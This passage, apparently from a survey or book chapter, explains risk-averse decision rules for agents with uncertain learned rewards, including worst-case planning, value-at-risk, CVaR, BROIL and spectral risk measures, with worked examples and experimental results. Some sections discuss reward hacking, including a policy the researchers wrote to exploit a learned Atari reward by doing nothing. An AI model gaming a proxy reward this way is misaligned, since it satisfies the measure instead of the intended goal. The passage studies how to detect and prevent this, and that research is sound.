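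Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a more ambitious guarantee for an idealised agent. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. At each step the agent takes world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold c. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. It instead hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, when its own worst-case return is zero, or when the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than that worst case under a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn from the posterior.

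Cohen and Hutter show that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, consider a copy of the true world in which everything is the same until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the truth. If the agent's set includes the copy, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

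(1 − c) / (prior probability of the copy)

If the copy has a prior probability of one in a thousand, keeping this risk below 1% requires a c of 0.99999. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy both have positive prior probability, that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that the hypotheses include the copy for each event in question. They also assume computing power that no real agent has. The results about the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent may keep asking. The safety result also covers welcome events, so the agent is as unlikely to cause an unprecedented cure on its own initiative as an unprecedented disaster. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the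 mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

### One absurd hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe because it takes seriously worlds for which it has no particular evidence, but such hypotheses can also make the worst-case rule choose badly. Suppose we add a sixth hypothesis to the crossing example, with a probability of one in a million, under which the detour is worth −1,000 and crossing is worth 0. This lowers the detour's expected return by only 0.001. But the detour's lowest return is now −1,000, against −500 for crossing, so an agent that can't randomise crosses. An agent that can randomise crosses with probability 2/3, as if the sixth hypothesis had a probability of 1/3, which limits its expected loss to about 333 under either bad hypothesis.

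The rule also fails when the set of plausible rewards is too broad. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy can do well in the worst case if the set contains enough rewards, since no policy can optimise both a typical reward and its inverse. For example, if only one of two states is valuable and the agent doesn't know which, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

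Designers can narrow the set of plausible rewards by assuming more about the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, admit every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in situations that a reference policy visits. Nothing constrains the rewards elsewhere, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. To avoid excessive caution, they also tried admitting only weighted sums of known features. This version had the best worst-case results when the features were right, but its performance declined when the true reward included features it had left out. A narrower set makes the agent less cautious but is more likely to exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

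Sampling hypotheses from a posterior, as in Lavaland, creates a further difficulty because the agent's caution then depends partly on the number of samples, and one extra sample can change the policy. In the original crossing example, two of the five hypotheses make crossing a loss, with a combined probability of 0.1. Ten samples miss both of them 35% of the time, and the agent then has no reason to take the detour. Fifty samples miss both only 0.5% of the time.

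The samples are also only as accurate as the posterior they come from. Bajgar and colleagues found that on a grid of nine squares, the older method AVRIL gave the rewards of five squares a standard deviation below 0.2, where accurate sampling gave between 40 and 64. The lowest of a thousand samples from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. For these five squares, that is less than 1 point below the mean under AVRIL's posterior, when it should be about 130 or more.

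### Cutting the set at a threshold

The usual reply is to leave out hypotheses too improbable to take seriously, as Cohen and Hutter do with their share c. A c of 0.95 removes the absurd sixth hypothesis but keeps the −500 one, so the agent takes the detour. This is sensible, but it requires probabilities, and the rule was attractive mainly because it didn't need them.

In the original five-hypothesis example, the three hypotheses under which crossing is harmless have a combined probability of 0.9. The agent has no reason to avoid crossing if c is below 0.9, but it takes the detour if c is 0.9 or above. A small change in c can therefore determine whether the agent ignores a possible disaster or plans around it.

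The result can also depend on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. With c at 0.65, the agent keeps only the +50 and +40 hypotheses and crosses. If the designer splits the +50 hypothesis into ten near-identical versions with a probability of 0.04 each, every version ranks below the −500 and −40 hypotheses, which have 0.05 each. Both losing hypotheses then enter the set, and the agent takes the detour even though its beliefs about the value of crossing have not changed.

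A softer method weighs each hypothesis by its probability instead of discarding some. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. The most harm that any member predicts is then an upper bound on the true risk. Since real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues multiply the harm each theory predicts by its posterior probability and use the theory with the largest product. For the losses from crossing, this picks the −500 hypothesis, with a product of 25, over the −40 hypothesis, with a product of 2, until the probability of the −500 hypothesis falls below 0.004. The paper proves that, after enough independent observations, the chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, provided that the true theory had a positive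 prior probability.

The worst-case rule with a threshold keeps some of its resistance to error. The shift of one percentage point of probability from +50 to −500 reverses a risk-neutral agent's decision, but an agent with c at 0.95 takes the detour both before and after it. The same shift would change the decision of an agent with c at 0.895, because the three harmless hypotheses would then cover only 0.89.

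## The case for value-at-risk

A worst-case rule with a threshold discards the same improbable hypotheses for every policy. *Value-at-risk*, or VaR, instead discards the hypotheses that are worst for the policy under consideration, up to a total probability that the designer chooses. The policy's VaR is the lowest return among the hypotheses that remain. With a tail fraction of α,

VaR_α(π) = the largest t for which P( J(π, R) ≥ t ) ≥ 1 − α

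Operations researchers call maximising this number the *percentile criterion*. In the crossing example, crossing returns at least −40 with probability 0.95 and at least 0 with probability 0.9. Its VaR is therefore −40 at a tail fraction of 0.05 and 0 at 0.10. The detour's VaR is 0 at every tail fraction, so an agent using 0.05 takes the detour and an agent using 0.10 is indifferent.

### A promise that people can check against a standard

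A VaR of 12 at a tail fraction of 0.05 means that the true return is at least 12 with 95% probability. Someone who knows nothing about reward learning can compare that with the lowest return they would accept.

VaR also avoids some of the oddities of a threshold. It depends only on the distribution of returns, so splitting one hypothesis into ten near-identical versions makes no difference. The detour's VaR also stays at 0 despite the absurd one-in-a-million hypothesis under which the detour is worth −1,000.

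Value-at-risk (VaR) is the largest return that a policy meets or exceeds with at least 95% probability. It is less conservative than planning for the worst case in a *credible region*, a set of hypotheses about the reward with a combined probability of at least 95%. Whenever the true reward lies in the region, the policy earns at least its lowest return there. VaR therefore can't be lower than that worst case, and it is often higher.

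The most important argument for using VaR with learned rewards is that it needs no estimate of the far tail. We cannot distinguish a score of −500 from one of −700 using people's comparisons, but the VaR of crossing at the 0.05 level is −40 either way. More generally, applying the same increasing function to every return never changes which policy has the highest VaR. The scores therefore need not be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, though the agent must still be able to rank returns across hypotheses.

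### Bounds for policies learned from demonstrations

VaR entered Bayesian reward learning as a way to judge a policy before deployment. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its possible loss is too high, the robot should ask for more demonstrations.

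The method measures a policy's loss under a reward hypothesis by its regret. It samples rewards from the posterior and rescales each one so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1, since otherwise doubling a reward would double the loss. It then computes the policy's loss under every sample and sorts the losses. A quantile from a finite sample can be too low by chance, so the method picks a slightly larger loss. With 1,000 samples and a tail fraction of 0.05, it reports the 40th largest loss instead of the 51st, which gives 95% confidence that the true quantile is no higher. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but successive draws from the sampler are not quite independent.

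On 200 random 9×9 grids, the average VaR bound on loss from a single demonstration was 0.94 at a tail fraction of 0.05. Across different numbers of demonstrations, the true loss stayed below the bound in 98% of trials. An older theoretical bound was 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. This comparison overstates VaR's advantage, because no policy can lose more than 10 with these weights and a discount factor of 0.9, so the older bound excluded no possible loss.

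In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave a system one 100-step demonstration of safe driving and had it rank three policies. The first avoids collisions but prefers the right-hand lane, the second ignores other cars, and the third tries to hit them. The VaR bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A worst-case bound over all possible reward weights gave 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, so the safe policy came last. This happened because the worst-case bound relied on a reward that penalized the safe policy's lane preference, although the demonstrator had changed lanes at random, which made that reward very unlikely.

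The bounds are only as reliable as the posterior. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the method assumed near-perfect demonstrations, the bounds often fell below the true loss. The 95% confidence also applies only to a policy fixed in advance. Brown and Niekum go on to improve a policy step by step, keeping the changes that most reduce its estimated VaR of loss. This search can favour policies whose losses the sample happens to underestimate, another case of the optimizer's curse. Re-estimating the final policy's VaR on fresh samples would give a fair check.

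Later work uses the same bounds to guide learning. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot picks queries that should lower the VaR of its loss. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses VaR to decide when the robot has seen enough demonstrations.

### An Atari policy that does nothing

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to video games. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from 12 ranked demonstrations without seeing the game's score. A neural network first learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, and each reward hypothesis is a weighted sum of those numbers. Scoring a policy under every sampled reward takes one matrix multiplication, and drawing 100,000 samples takes about five minutes on a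 laptop.

The researchers noticed that the learned rewards seemed to favour long games, so they wrote a policy to exploit this by doing nothing. In the shooting game Beam Rider, it survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, it never releases the ball. They compared this policy with four others, A to D, trained for increasing lengths of time on the real score.

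| Game and policy | Mean under the posterior | VaR at 0.05 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider, D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

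An agent choosing by the mean would prefer doing nothing in Beam Rider to any of policies A to D, but VaR ranks doing nothing far below all of them. Doing nothing earns only about 0.001 per step on average, and at the 5% quantile it loses about 0.016 per step. Over nearly 100,000 steps, this small uncertainty about the reward for each idle step adds up to a very large spread in total reward.

The Breakout results are less encouraging. Doing nothing has a higher VaR than policy A, which plays the game, and the policy with by far the best true score has the lowest VaR. Brown and colleagues explain that the best demonstration scored only 32, so the evidence did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower bricks. A low VaR indicates that a policy has gone well beyond the evidence, which can result from either cheating or unusually good play.

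Ranking one run of each unfamiliar policy against the demonstrations resolved the confusion. The VaR of the high-scoring policy rose to 289.1 and that of doing nothing fell to −13.5. VaR was therefore useful for finding policies that a person should look at. These experiments used it to evaluate finished policies, and nobody trained a policy to maximise it.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

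Computing one policy's VaR from samples only requires sorting its returns, but finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) finds that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007), a set of slides on their joint work, reports that the problem is NP-hard with a general distribution over rewards, even if the agent knows exactly how the environment behaves. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as problems grow.

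Value-at-risk is hard to optimize because the agent must choose which reward hypotheses to disregard. Suppose the posterior consists of 1,000 equally likely rewards and the tail fraction is 0.05, so the agent may disregard any 50. Once those are chosen, a linear program can solve the ordinary worst-case problem over the remaining 950. But there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50, and the best choice depends on the policy, which in turn depends on the choice.

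The problem becomes easy if the rewards jointly follow a bell curve. Every policy's return then follows one too, and at a tail fraction of 0.05

VaR(π) = E[ J(π, R) ] − 1.64 · (standard deviation of J(π, R))

Maximising this is a second-order cone program, a standard problem that commercial software solves quickly. Mannor's example is a machine whose repair costs are uncertain. One repair costs 130 on average with a variance of 1, and another costs 100 on average with a variance of 800. Leaving discounting aside, the VaR rule picks the first despite its higher average cost, because with 95% probability it costs at most about 132, compared with about 147 for the second.

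*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends this result to other distributions with the same elliptical symmetry, which a lopsided posterior lacks. In the crossing example, the bell-curve formula gives −190 at a tail fraction of 0.05, where the true VaR is −40, and −202 at 0.04, where the true VaR is −500. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) objects that the method also needs the precise reward distribution, which a designer seldom has.

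### Working state by state

Another approach is to maximise a lower bound on VaR that is easier to optimise. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) do this for agents that know the reward but are unsure how the environment behaves. That setting is harder in one respect, since even worst-case planning can be intractable. In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) constructs NP-hard cases for deterministic policies with only two candidate models of the environment.

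Ordinary planning algorithms start with a guess v(s) at the value of each state. They repeatedly replace it with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Lobo and colleagues replace the average in this update with a quantile:

new v(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and VaR is taken over the posterior for the transition probabilities P. This update is called the *VaR Bellman operator*. Repeating the update always converges to a single set of values.

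To guarantee a return with probability 1 − δ, the agent uses a tail fraction of α = δ/S at each state, where S is the number of states. Each state's estimate is then too high with probability at most δ/S, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most δ. The value at the starting state is therefore a lower bound on the policy's VaR at δ. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, the tail fraction at each state is 0.001, so the agent again has to estimate a far tail, which VaR was supposed to make unnecessary.

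The main advantage of value-at-risk (VaR) is over planning for the worst case in a credible region, which can be too pessimistic. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, an action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and mean probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At a tail fraction of 0.2, they report a VaR of 0.17, compared with 0.025 for the worst case in an 80% credible region. (The exact VaR for their distribution is about 0.15, still well above 0.025.) The worst case is so low because the region allows for errors in every direction, including errors in how probability is split between the two outcomes with equal rewards. Applying that whole allowance to the bad outcome raises its probability to 0.18. With plenty of data, credible regions are too wide in some directions by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. For 50 states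 and a tail fraction of 0.05, the factor is about 5.

Tests of the VaR method on planning problems measured the 5th percentile of each policy's return over models held back from training. In a pest-control problem with 50 states, the VaR method scored −4,577, while the best method based on credible regions scored −5,408. On a small river-swimming task, the two methods were too close to separate. In inventory management, a method that aims at the average return scored slightly higher than VaR, 460.6 to 458.0. At a tail fraction of 0.3, the average-return method also beat VaR in two other problems. All these experiments had uncertain dynamics but a known reward, so they are only indirect evidence about uncertain rewards.

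### Blindness beyond the quantile

If the −500 in the crossing example becomes −5,000,000, the VaR of crossing is still −40 at a tail fraction of 0.05 and 0 at 0.10. An agent using 0.30 calculates a VaR of 40 and crosses, although the average return is now about −250,000. Searching for the highest VaR can even worsen outcomes in the cases it ignores, because the search will accept any loss there for a slight gain at the quantile.

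VaR needs no estimate of the far tail, and a defender can say that the agent should not pretend to know exactly how bad a disaster is. But a designer often knows roughly that one disaster is thousands of times worse than another, and VaR doesn't use that knowledge either.

Value-at-risk (VaR) can also be very sensitive to probabilities. Moving one percentage point from the +50 hypothesis to the −500 one lowers the 0.05-level VaR of crossing from −40 to −500, because the disaster's probability rises to 0.06 and exceeds the ignored 5%. A smoother posterior would soften the drop. With a smaller tail fraction, VaR would reflect rarer disasters, but the agent would need many more samples and a posterior that is accurate about rare hypotheses.

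### When hedging looks dangerous

Suppose the robot must cross one of two uncertain regions, or spend half its time in each. Each region independently has a 96% chance of being worth +1 and a 4% chance of being worth −100. The table gives the probability of each return, the VaR at 0.05, and the CVaR at 0.05, which is the average return over the worst 5% of cases.

| Policy | +1 | −49.5 | −100 | VaR | CVaR |
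|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one region | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | +1 | −79.8 |
| Half in each | 0.9216 | 0.0768 | 0.0016 | −49.5 | −51.1 |

Staking everything on one region and splitting the time between two both average −3.04. Splitting makes the −100 outcome 25 times rarer, so most people would regard it as the cautious choice. But it also raises the chance of losing anything from 4% to 7.84%, above the 5% that VaR leaves out. VaR therefore ranks staking everything on one region much higher, while CVaR ranks splitting higher. VaR thus violates the finance axiom that diversifying should never add risk.

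The same example shows how a search for the best policy can get stuck. If the robot spends 90% of its time in one region and 10% in the other, its VaR is −9.1, which is lower than at either extreme, so each extreme is a separate peak. A bell-curve posterior creates no such dip when the tail fraction is below one half, which is why that case is easy to solve.

If the robot can also stay out of both regions for a return of 0, an agent maximising expected reward stays out because going in loses 3.04 on average, while the VaR agent goes in because +1 is more than 0.

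## The case for CVaR and other spectral measures

The value-at-risk agent enters a dangerous region because its score depends only on one quantile, no matter how low the returns below it are. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, averages all the returns in the worst fraction of cases. It is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk.

In the crossing example, the worst 10% of cases are split equally between the −500 and −40 hypotheses, so crossing has a CVaR of −270 at the 0.10 level.

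| Tail fraction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of crossing | −500 | −270 | −90 | −25 | 0 |
| VaR of crossing | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

At a tail fraction of 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, +5. The detour scores 0 at every tail fraction, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the detour at any fraction below 0.9. CVaR also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the disaster scores −5,000,000 instead of −500, CVaR at 0.30 falls from −90 to about −833,000, while VaR stays at 40.

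A policy's CVaR is never higher than its VaR at the same tail fraction, because the average of the tail cannot exceed its upper edge. A policy with a CVaR of 12 at 0.05 therefore returns at least 12 with 95% probability. This is the same guarantee that made VaR attractive, but CVaR also gives the average return in the worst 5% of cases, which here is 12.

### A formula without a quantile

Computing one policy's CVaR only takes sorting and averaging. Searching for the best policy looks harder, because the hypotheses that make up the tail change from policy to policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this difficulty with a formula that does not mention the tail. They wrote it for financial losses. For a return X it reads

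CVaR_α(X) = max over t of { t − (1/α) · E[ max(0, t − X) ] }

Here t is a trial threshold, and max(0, t − X) is the amount by which the return falls short of it. If we raise t slightly, the first term grows by the same amount. The shortfall also grows by that amount, but only in cases where X is below t, so the second term grows by P(X < t)/α times as much. Raising t therefore increases the expression as long as less than α of the probability lies below t, and decreases it after that. The best t is the VaR. There the expression equals the VaR minus the average shortfall in the tail, and that difference is the average return in the tail.

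For crossing at a tail fraction of 0.10, t = −500 gives −500, t = −40 and t = 0 both give −270, and t = 40 gives −350. The maximum is −270, as before.

The agent can now search for the policy and the threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this search finds the policy with the best CVaR and also gives that policy's VaR. Returns are linear in the visit weights d(s, a), so the combined objective is concave, and the search can't get stuck at a merely local maximum, as a search for the highest VaR can.

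For a normal posterior, CVaR at 0.05 is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, so it ranks policies almost exactly as VaR at 0.02 does.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a smooth distribution, but a reward posterior is usually a list of samples, with a lump of probability on each. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to such lists and shows that CVaR still satisfies the finance axioms, including the one about diversification. When a lump lies partly inside the tail, CVaR "splits the atom", according to *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, an abstract for a talk, and counts only the part inside. With a tail fraction of 0.08, the tail contains all of the −500 hypothesis and three fifths of the −40 one, so CVaR is −327.5. Averaging every return at or below the VaR would give −270, and averaging only those strictly below it would give −500.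 The formula with t handles the split automatically.

### A margin for error in the probabilities

CVaR can also be read as a worst case over probabilities. Suppose an adversary may replace each hypothesis's probability pᵢ with a new probability qᵢ, as long as no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/α. The lowest expected return that the adversary can produce is the CVaR:

CVaR_α = min over q of Σ qᵢ · Jᵢ, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1

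where Jᵢ is the policy's return under hypothesis i. The adversary raises the worst hypothesis to its cap, then the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. That amounts to averaging over the worst share α. With a tail fraction of 0.10, each probability can grow at most tenfold, so the −500 and −40 hypotheses go from 0.05 to 0.5 each, and the expected return of crossing is −270.

CVaR gives the designer a guarantee when the posterior may be wrong. If no hypothesis's correct probability is more than ten times its posterior probability, the policy's expected return under the correct probabilities is at least its CVaR at 0.10. CVaR is thus a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule in which the tail fraction defines the set of distributions.

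The cap also explains why CVaR handles hypotheses that mislead the worst-case rule. Under the absurd hypothesis, which has a probability of one in a million, the detour is worth −1,000. Multiplying that probability by ten lowers the detour's CVaR to only −0.01, so the agent still takes the detour. Splitting a hypothesis into ten near-identical versions changes nothing, because their caps add up to the original cap. Small errors in the probabilities also have moderate effects. For example, moving one percentage point from the +50 hypothesis to the −500 one lowers the CVaR of crossing at 0.10 from −270 to −316.

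Multiplying a probability does not help when the posterior assigns almost no probability to the truth, as can happen with an overconfident method such as AVRIL. Some of AVRIL's bell curves are so narrow that no practical multiplier could make the probability of a 40-point error noticeable.

### BROIL, a linear program for the whole policy

Brown and colleagues used the formula to build a planning method for uncertain rewards, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, or BROIL. It maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR:

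λ · E[ J(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α( J(π, R) )

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent maximises only expected reward, and at 0 it maximises only CVaR. Brown and colleagues included expected reward because attending only to unlikely events can make an agent far too cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

The method takes a list of sampled hypotheses rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ and works as follows:

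1. The unknowns are the visit weights d(s, a), the threshold t, and a shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis.
2. The visit weights must describe behaviour that is possible in the environment. For every state, the total weight on leaving it equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted weight on arriving: Σ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′).
3. The return under hypothesis i is Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a), and the shortfalls must satisfy zᵢ ≥ t − Jᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0.
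4. A solver maximises λ Σ pᵢJᵢ + (1 − λ) · ( t − (1/α) Σ pᵢzᵢ ).
5. The policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total weight on that state.

Every line is linear in the unknowns, so standard software finds the best policy in polynomial time. (The appendix to the original text has a plus sign before the shortfall term, which would leave the program with no maximum.) On a laptop, BROIL took about two minutes for a grid with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues compare this with about two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a similar grid, where the reward was known and the risk came from chance. The two minutes do not include sampling the posterior, which in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward.

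Brown and colleagues illustrated the method with a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement costs follow a bell curve. The cost of doing nothing is low on average, but its distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 sets of costs and used a tail fraction of 0.01. When λ is 1, the agent never replaces anything. When λ is 0, it always replaces parts at the last stage and sometimes does so at the second and third. At intermediate values of λ, it gives up a little average return for a large improvement in CVaR.

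The agent randomises between replacing parts and doing nothing because each action has its own unknown cost, and mixing them limits its exposure to either. VaR can penalise this kind of hedging. As with the coin toss in the crossing example, the benefit comes from averaging over many visits.

In their other study, Brown and colleagues used an ambiguous demonstration on a small grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walked to the exit through white cells, which suggests that red is worse but doesn't show by how much. The demonstration did not cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out goes through red. They sampled 2,000 rewards from the posterior and used a tail fraction of 0.05. An agent that maximised the mean took the shortcut. An agent that maximised CVaR alone also crossed one red cell, because white cells might be penalised too and a longer route passes through more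 of them. When they measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the CVaR agent avoided red completely.

LPAL, which plans against the worst reward, avoided red cells but also tried to match how often the demonstrator met each kind of cell. It moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a risk-neutral method that also matches the demonstrator's totals, sometimes walked away from the exit. BROIL had better average and tail performance than both, but this was close to guaranteed because Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The comparison shows how far the other methods fall short by that standard, but not which policy would do best if the posterior described the true reward badly. Two of the paper's reviewers also worried about a misspecified posterior, and one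 of them was not convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust an agent's caution.

### From linear programs to trained policies

A linear program needs a list of states and a model of the environment, which most robots lack. Javed and colleagues therefore adapted BROIL to *policy gradients*, a family of methods that run a policy, see which actions led to high returns, and make those actions more likely. Their version, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the recorded behaviour under every reward hypothesis, and tries each of the resulting returns as the threshold t. It then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update in which the weight on hypothesis i is

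pᵢ · ( λ + (1 − λ)/α ) if Jᵢ ≤ t, and pᵢ · λ otherwise

With λ at 0.8 and a tail fraction of 0.05, each hypothesis in the tail is weighted at 4.8 times its probability and each of the others at 0.8 times. The agent therefore trains on an average reward whose weights shift towards whichever hypotheses the current policy performs worst under.

The first tests gave the agent a known distribution over rewards. In the navigation task behind the crossing example, the robot drove straight through the grey regions when λ was high, partly avoided them at 0.45, and almost entirely avoided them at low values, which made its path longer. Policies trained with λ at 0 did worse than those trained with 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Setting λ to 0 optimizes only CVaR, so a perfect search would not have produced a lower CVaR there. Javed and colleagues attribute the instability of training at λ = 0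 to the sharp boundary of the tail. A small change in the policy can move a hypothesis into or out of the tail, which makes the weights jump.

Three further tasks required learning the reward from a few comparisons between demonstrations:

- **TrashBot:** a simulated robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It sees three comparisons.
- **Reacher:** a two-jointed arm should reach a target. It sees five comparisons, none of which shows the arm entering a region of uncertain value that sometimes lies in the way.
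- **Boxing:** an Atari game in which the score is the number of punches landed minus the number received. The agent sees three comparisons between mediocre games.

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other ways of learning from the same demonstrations. The table gives averages over 100 test episodes.

| Task and measure | λ | Training runs | PG-BROIL | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
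| TrashBot, trash collected | 0.8 | 10 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| TrashBot, steps in the grey border | 0.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reacher, steps on target | 0.15 | 3 | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reacher, steps in the uncertain region | 0.15 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Boxing, score | 0.3 | 3 | 23.9 | 1.7 |

The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which learned from the same comparisons but maximised the mean reward. It collected 1.6 pieces of trash in TrashBot. The demonstrations left it unclear whether the robot should earn reward for picking up trash or just for being in the white area, and the mean reward for the two was about equal. But a policy that idled in the white area did poorly under many individual hypotheses, so PG-BROIL gave those hypotheses extra weight and learned to collect trash. In Reacher, the mean reward for the uncertain region happened to be positive, and Bayesian REX spent 13.5 steps there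 on average, about eight times as many as PG-BROIL.

These results show that some caution can help when the evidence is thin, but they give little guidance on how much. The best λ ranged from 0.15 to 0.8. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value they found, which in TrashBot they judged by the trash collected and the time spent in the border. A designer who does not know the true reward could not choose λ that way. Three training runs are also few when outcomes vary so much. In Reacher, the standard deviation of the number of steps on target was about 60. In a separate TrashBot comparison in the appendix, their method collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the border. A rival method, GAIL, which learns to imitate the demonstrator, spent 0.35 steps there after 82 times as much practice, but collected 3.3 pieces.

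The experiments also hardly distinguish CVaR from the worst-case rule. Javed and colleagues kept 20 reward samples from each learned posterior, so a tail fraction of 0.05 covers one sample in TrashBot, and 0.10 covers two in Reacher and Boxing. In the navigation task they used 0.04, which covers only the −500 hypothesis. They therefore tested a mixture of the average and the lowest return in TrashBot and the navigation task.

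### Spectral risk measures

Maximising CVaR alone ignores everything outside the tail. Suppose one policy returns 1 under every hypothesis, while another returns 0 in the worst 5% of cases and 100 in the rest. At a tail fraction of 0.05, CVaR ranks the first policy higher. Mixing in the mean fixes this, and giving the mean a weight λ just above 0.01 is enough to reverse the ranking.

The mixture belongs to a larger family that Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002. A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return:

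ρ(π) = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the return at quantile q, with the worst cases near 0 and the best near 1. The weights w(q), called the *spectrum*, must not be negative, must average 1, and must never increase as outcomes get better. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, list the common choices for costs. Turned round for returns, they give these scores for the crossing:

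| Measure | Weight at quantile q | Score of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 5 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | 10 up to q = 0.10, then 0 | −270 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.8 | 2.8 up to q = 0.10, then 0.8 | −50 |
| Linear | 2(1 − q) | −31 |
| Power | 3(1 − q)² | −62 |
| Exponential | 3e^(−3q) / (1 − e^(−3)) | −62 |

The linear spectrum is equivalent to Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², so it gives the same score of −31 as before. VaR is not a spectral measure, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

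With a tail fraction of 0.10, the mixture's score for crossing is 5λ − 270(1 − λ), so the agent crosses only if λ exceeds about 0.98. At that value, the mixture weights the −500 hypothesis as if its probability were 5.9% instead of 5%. That slight adjustment is enough to cancel the small average gain of 5.

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) defines spectral measures as those that satisfy the standard finance axioms plus law invariance and comonotone additivity. *Law invariance* means that two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same score. *Comonotone additivity* means that when quantities always rise and fall together, the score of their sum is the sum of their scores. If two patches of grass have the same unknown value, crossing both has twice the CVaR of crossing one, or −540 at a tail fraction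 of 0.10. Spreading time over both patches doesn't improve the agent's score, because whatever makes one patch bad makes the other equally bad.

Computing with other spectra is not much harder than computing with CVaR. Any spectrum that falls in steps is a weighted average of CVaR spectra with different tail fractions, as the mixture is with fractions of 0.10 and 1. BROIL's linear program would need one threshold and one set of shortfalls for each step. A smooth spectrum needs many small steps or an approximate method.

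### Spectral measures for a language model

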